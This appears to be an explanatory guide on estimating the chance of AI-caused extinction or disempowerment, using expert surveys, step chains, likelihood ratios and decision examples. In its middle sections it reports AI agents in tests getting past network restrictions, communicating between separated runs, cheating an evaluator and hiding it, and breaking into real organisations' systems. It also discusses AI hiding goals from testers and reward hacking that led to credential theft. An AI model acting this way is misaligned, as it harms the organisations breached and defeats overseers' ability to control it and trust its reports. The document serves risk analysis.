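Several hundred people answered ESPAI's 100-year question, so sampling error is small. Respondents' shared mistakes and the framing of the question add much more uncertainty. For example, ESPAI's median doubled when the question mentioned losing control.

The reader can't calculate an exact range from these problems, but she can use other groups' answers to estimate how wide it should be. The safety leaders' 25% is a reasonable upper end. For the lower end, she could raise the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction slightly, to about 0.5%, to allow for disempowerment. This gives her a range of 0.5% to 25% around her baseline of 5%.

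This range shows how far from 5% a well-informed person's estimate could reasonably be, and how far the reader should be willing to move her own estimate if she learns more.

### Check the figure by splitting it into steps

A reader can test the survey figure by breaking the risk from hostile superintelligence into a chain of events and estimating the probability of each step. The probability of the whole chain is the product of these estimates, provided that each one assumes the earlier steps have happened. The estimates below are invented.

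| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps |
|---|---|
| People build AI far more capable than humans by 2100 | 80% |
| At least one such AI pursues goals against human interests | 40% |
| People fail to stop or correct it | 50% |
| Extinction or permanent disempowerment follows by 2100 | 60% |
| Whole chain | 9.6% |

The result is almost twice the survey's 5%, although the survey covered every way in which AI could cause the outcome, including misuse. The reader can't accept both figures, so either she thinks the typical researcher underestimates the danger, or one of her four estimates is too high. She should check each step for mistakes but not keep adjusting the steps until they produce 5%, because then they would no longer test the survey.

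Most of the disagreement is probably about later steps than the first, since the sceptical and worried participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's two-month debate both put the chance that a similar claim is true at about 90%.

LEAP's forecasts for slow and rapid progress allow a calculation with fewer steps, but the reader needs a probability for each speed. According to a comment on the announcement *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert expected 23% of panellists to say that the rapid scenario best matches progress by 2030. The institute first presented this figure as the probability of rapid progress and later corrected the description. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate could also answer 23%, if they expected that share of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. Using 23% as a rough weight for rapid progress, and treating everything else as slow, gives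 about a 4% chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2100.

Another check is to compare the risk from AI with the risk from all causes together. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, assuming rapid progress, the median LEAP expert gave a 15% chance that a catastrophe from any cause would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, and a 10% chance that AI would cause such a catastrophe. Someone who puts the AI figure at 25% must put the total at 25% or more. But experts disagree about which catastrophes to count as caused by AI. Some think AI is becoming so entangled with other dangers that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine, while others treat those dangers as large risks in their own right.

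### Why long chains give low answers

In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages. He gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each one, or about 2% overall, and Trump won the nomination. A single result can't prove that 2% was wrong. But a candidate who survives the first three stages has shown he is stronger than he seemed, so his chances in the fourth should rise.

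Long chains about AI can have the same flaw. Suppose the reader adds a step in which the AI hides its goals during testing. She might give this a 30% chance for AI systems in general, which would cut her result from 9.6% to 2.9%. But by this point in the chain, the AI is far more capable than its testers and has goals they would reject, so 80% may be more reasonable, which gives 7.7%. The step also may not be necessary for the harm to occur, because a company could see warning signs and release the system anyway. Multiplying by the step leaves out that possibility.

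People also hesitate to assign a step 98% even when it is nearly certain. Multiplied together, ten steps at 98% each give 82%, while ten at 80% give 11%.

Breaking a question into many steps can also make catastrophe seem too likely. If safety requires ten precautions to work and each has a 90% chance, multiplying gives only a 35% chance that all ten work. But one good precaution may be enough, and engineers who get the first nine right will probably get the tenth right too. A reader can guard against both errors by using only a few steps and by estimating the chances of catastrophe and of a good outcome separately. If the two estimates add up to much more or less than 100%, she has probably missed something.

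### Update on later evidence

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence should change a probability. It is the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. The reader multiplies her odds by this ratio. If she starts at 5%, her odds are 1 to 19, and a ratio of 3 makes them 3 to 19, or 13.6%. The same evidence would raise a starting probability of 0.5% to 1.5%, and one of 25% to 50%. People who agree on the strength of the evidence can still disagree widely about the risk if they start from different probabilities.

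In the summer of 2026, AI companies disclosed evidence that none of the respondents to ESPAI, XPT, LEAP's May survey or the poll of safety leaders could have taken into account. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) summarises a United Nations scientific panel's findings on events at OpenAI between May and July. AI agents in the company's internal training and cybersecurity tests got past network restrictions and communicated between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate. They cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and found three incidents, later four, in which its Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations.

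### How much should the break-ins count?

The chance of seeing some evidence can't be more than 100%, which limits the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 3 requires that the break-ins had at most a one-in-three chance of happening if the claim is false.

For near-term harm, a ratio of 2 seems reasonable. LEAP's experts gave about a 16% chance that AI will cause an event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2031. The incidents involved real break-ins, and LEAP's forecasters had named cyberattacks among the most likely causes of such an event. If the incidents had a 60% chance of happening in a world heading for a major event and a 30% chance otherwise, the ratio is 2 and the estimate rises to 28%. A ratio of 3 would give 36%, which is probably too high, because anyone following AI in early 2026 already had reason to expect incidents of this kind. The *International AI Safety Report*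 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) had stated in February that models were increasingly able to tell tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations.

The ratio should be lower for hostile superintelligence. The agents were in training or taking cybersecurity tests, and the Los Angeles Times describes about 700 of them hacking another company to solve a problem. That looks more like taking an assigned task too far than hostility to people. It is still worrying, because a superhuman AI could do enormous damage that way. But we would probably see such break-ins during the development of capable agents even if people ultimately kept control of AI.

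There is also a large gap between hacking a computer and killing everyone. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Eric Xing compares making a deadly virus to building a Lego model without instructions, because the sequence, temperature and surroundings all have to be right. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project replies that many people already ask AI systems which laboratory experiments to run, so a much smarter system could trick someone into building the virus for it. We can't tell from the break-ins which of them is right.

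A reader might therefore put the chance of such incidents by September 2026 at 60% if AI will cause extinction or disempowerment by 2100, and at 40% if it won't. That gives a ratio of 1.5 and raises her 5% to 7.3%. Someone who found the incidents more surprising could defend a ratio of 2, which gives 9.5%. A ratio much above 2 would need evidence about the later steps, such as an AI that kept resisting correction after people discovered what it was doing.

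The reader can check her reasoning by considering how she would have responded to a summer without break-ins. With the same numbers, such a summer would have had a 40% chance if the catastrophe is coming and a 60% chance if it isn't, so she should have lowered her estimate to 3.4%. If she wouldn't have lowered it at all, she shouldn't raise it after the break-ins.

*Who Can Say No?* agrees with the United Nations panel that humans' success in stopping the agents offers no assurance about more capable systems. People can probably stop today's agents whether or not they will be able to stop a superintelligence. Success now is therefore almost equally likely in both cases, so the likelihood ratio is close to one.

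### Avoid counting evidence twice

Readers count evidence twice if they start from an estimate that already reflects it and then update on it again. Evan Hubinger gave his estimate of more than 10% in September 2026, after the break-ins became public, so a reader who starts from his figure and then updates on the break-ins counts them twice. The same applies to Paul Christiano, who Chivers reports said in September that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of losing control very soon. Christiano may have had other evidence, but an outsider can't tell how much of his concern comes from incidents she already knows about.

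Related incidents also don't each justify a full update. Anthropic searched its transcripts because OpenAI had disclosed its own incidents, and similar training at both companies may have caused similar behaviour. Financial Express describes an Anthropic experiment that suggests training can have this effect. Researchers trained a model in a setting where it could exploit weaknesses in its reward system, and the model later broke out of a simulated test environment and stole credentials. If a reader gives the OpenAI incidents a ratio of 1.5, a ratio of only 1.1 may be enough for the Anthropic incidents, because they are much less surprising once the reader knows about OpenAI's. Choosing one ratio for the whole summer, as in the example, is simpler.

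Two friends who compare estimates face the same problem. Suppose both start from 5% and both now say 10%. If each has seen independent evidence, their combined estimate should be about 19%. Tammet and colleagues give the formula, which multiplies the friends' current odds together and divides by the odds they both started from. But if both friends read about the same break-in, their combined estimate should stay at 10%.

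### State a range and see whether it matters

Multiplying the odds by 1.5 across the whole range raises 0.5% to about 0.7%, 5% to 7.3% and 25% to 33%. The reader can say that she puts the chance of extinction or disempowerment from AI by 2100 at about 7%, and that reasonable people could put it anywhere from just under 1% to a third. "7.3%" would suggest more precision than she has. Hostile superintelligence is only one of the possible causes, so if she trusts this figure, her estimate for hostile superintelligence must be no higher than 7%. Her chain of steps gave 9.6% even before she accounted for the break-ins, so she still has to reconcile the two estimates.

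For many choices, the exact probability makes no difference. Suppose a 35-year-old can pay $10,000 into a pension that will be worth $30,000, after inflation, when she retires. If there is a 1% chance that an AI catastrophe will stop her from collecting it, the expected payout is $29,700. If the chance is 10%, it is $27,000. Saving makes sense in both cases, and the expected payout would fall below $10,000 only if the chance of catastrophe exceeded two-thirds.

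Suppose a foundation has $20 million. It can buy malaria nets that save one life for every $5,000, or 4,000 lives. Or it can pay for AI safety research that would reduce the risk of human extinction by 1/100,000 of its current level. With 8 billion people alive, the research saves 800 expected lives if the risk is 1% and 8,000 if it is 10%. The foundation should buy the nets in the first case and pay for the research in the second. At 5%, both options save the same expected number of lives.

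Even the pooling rule can change the decision here. If one expert says 1%, another says 10% and the foundation trusts them equally, the mean is 5.5% and the average of log odds is 3.2%. The research would save 4,400 expected lives using the mean, more than the nets would, but only about 2,600 using the average of log odds. The mean is the better guide here because the foundation wants the average of the lives saved if the first expert is right (800) and if the second is right (8,000).

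The effect of the research is at least as uncertain as the risk. If the research reduced the risk by one part in a million, the nets would be better even if the probability of extinction were 10%. A foundation that spends months refining that probability but guesses how well its grants work is probably misdirecting its effort.

It may still be worth paying to find out which expert is right. If the foundation could learn this first, it would buy nets if the risk was 1% and pay for research if it was 10%, and would save an expected 6,000 lives instead of 4,400. But the answer may come too late, because AI improves quickly while evidence about its risks is slow to arrive and hard to interpret, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Governments may lock in measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave people unprotected if they wait for conclusive data.
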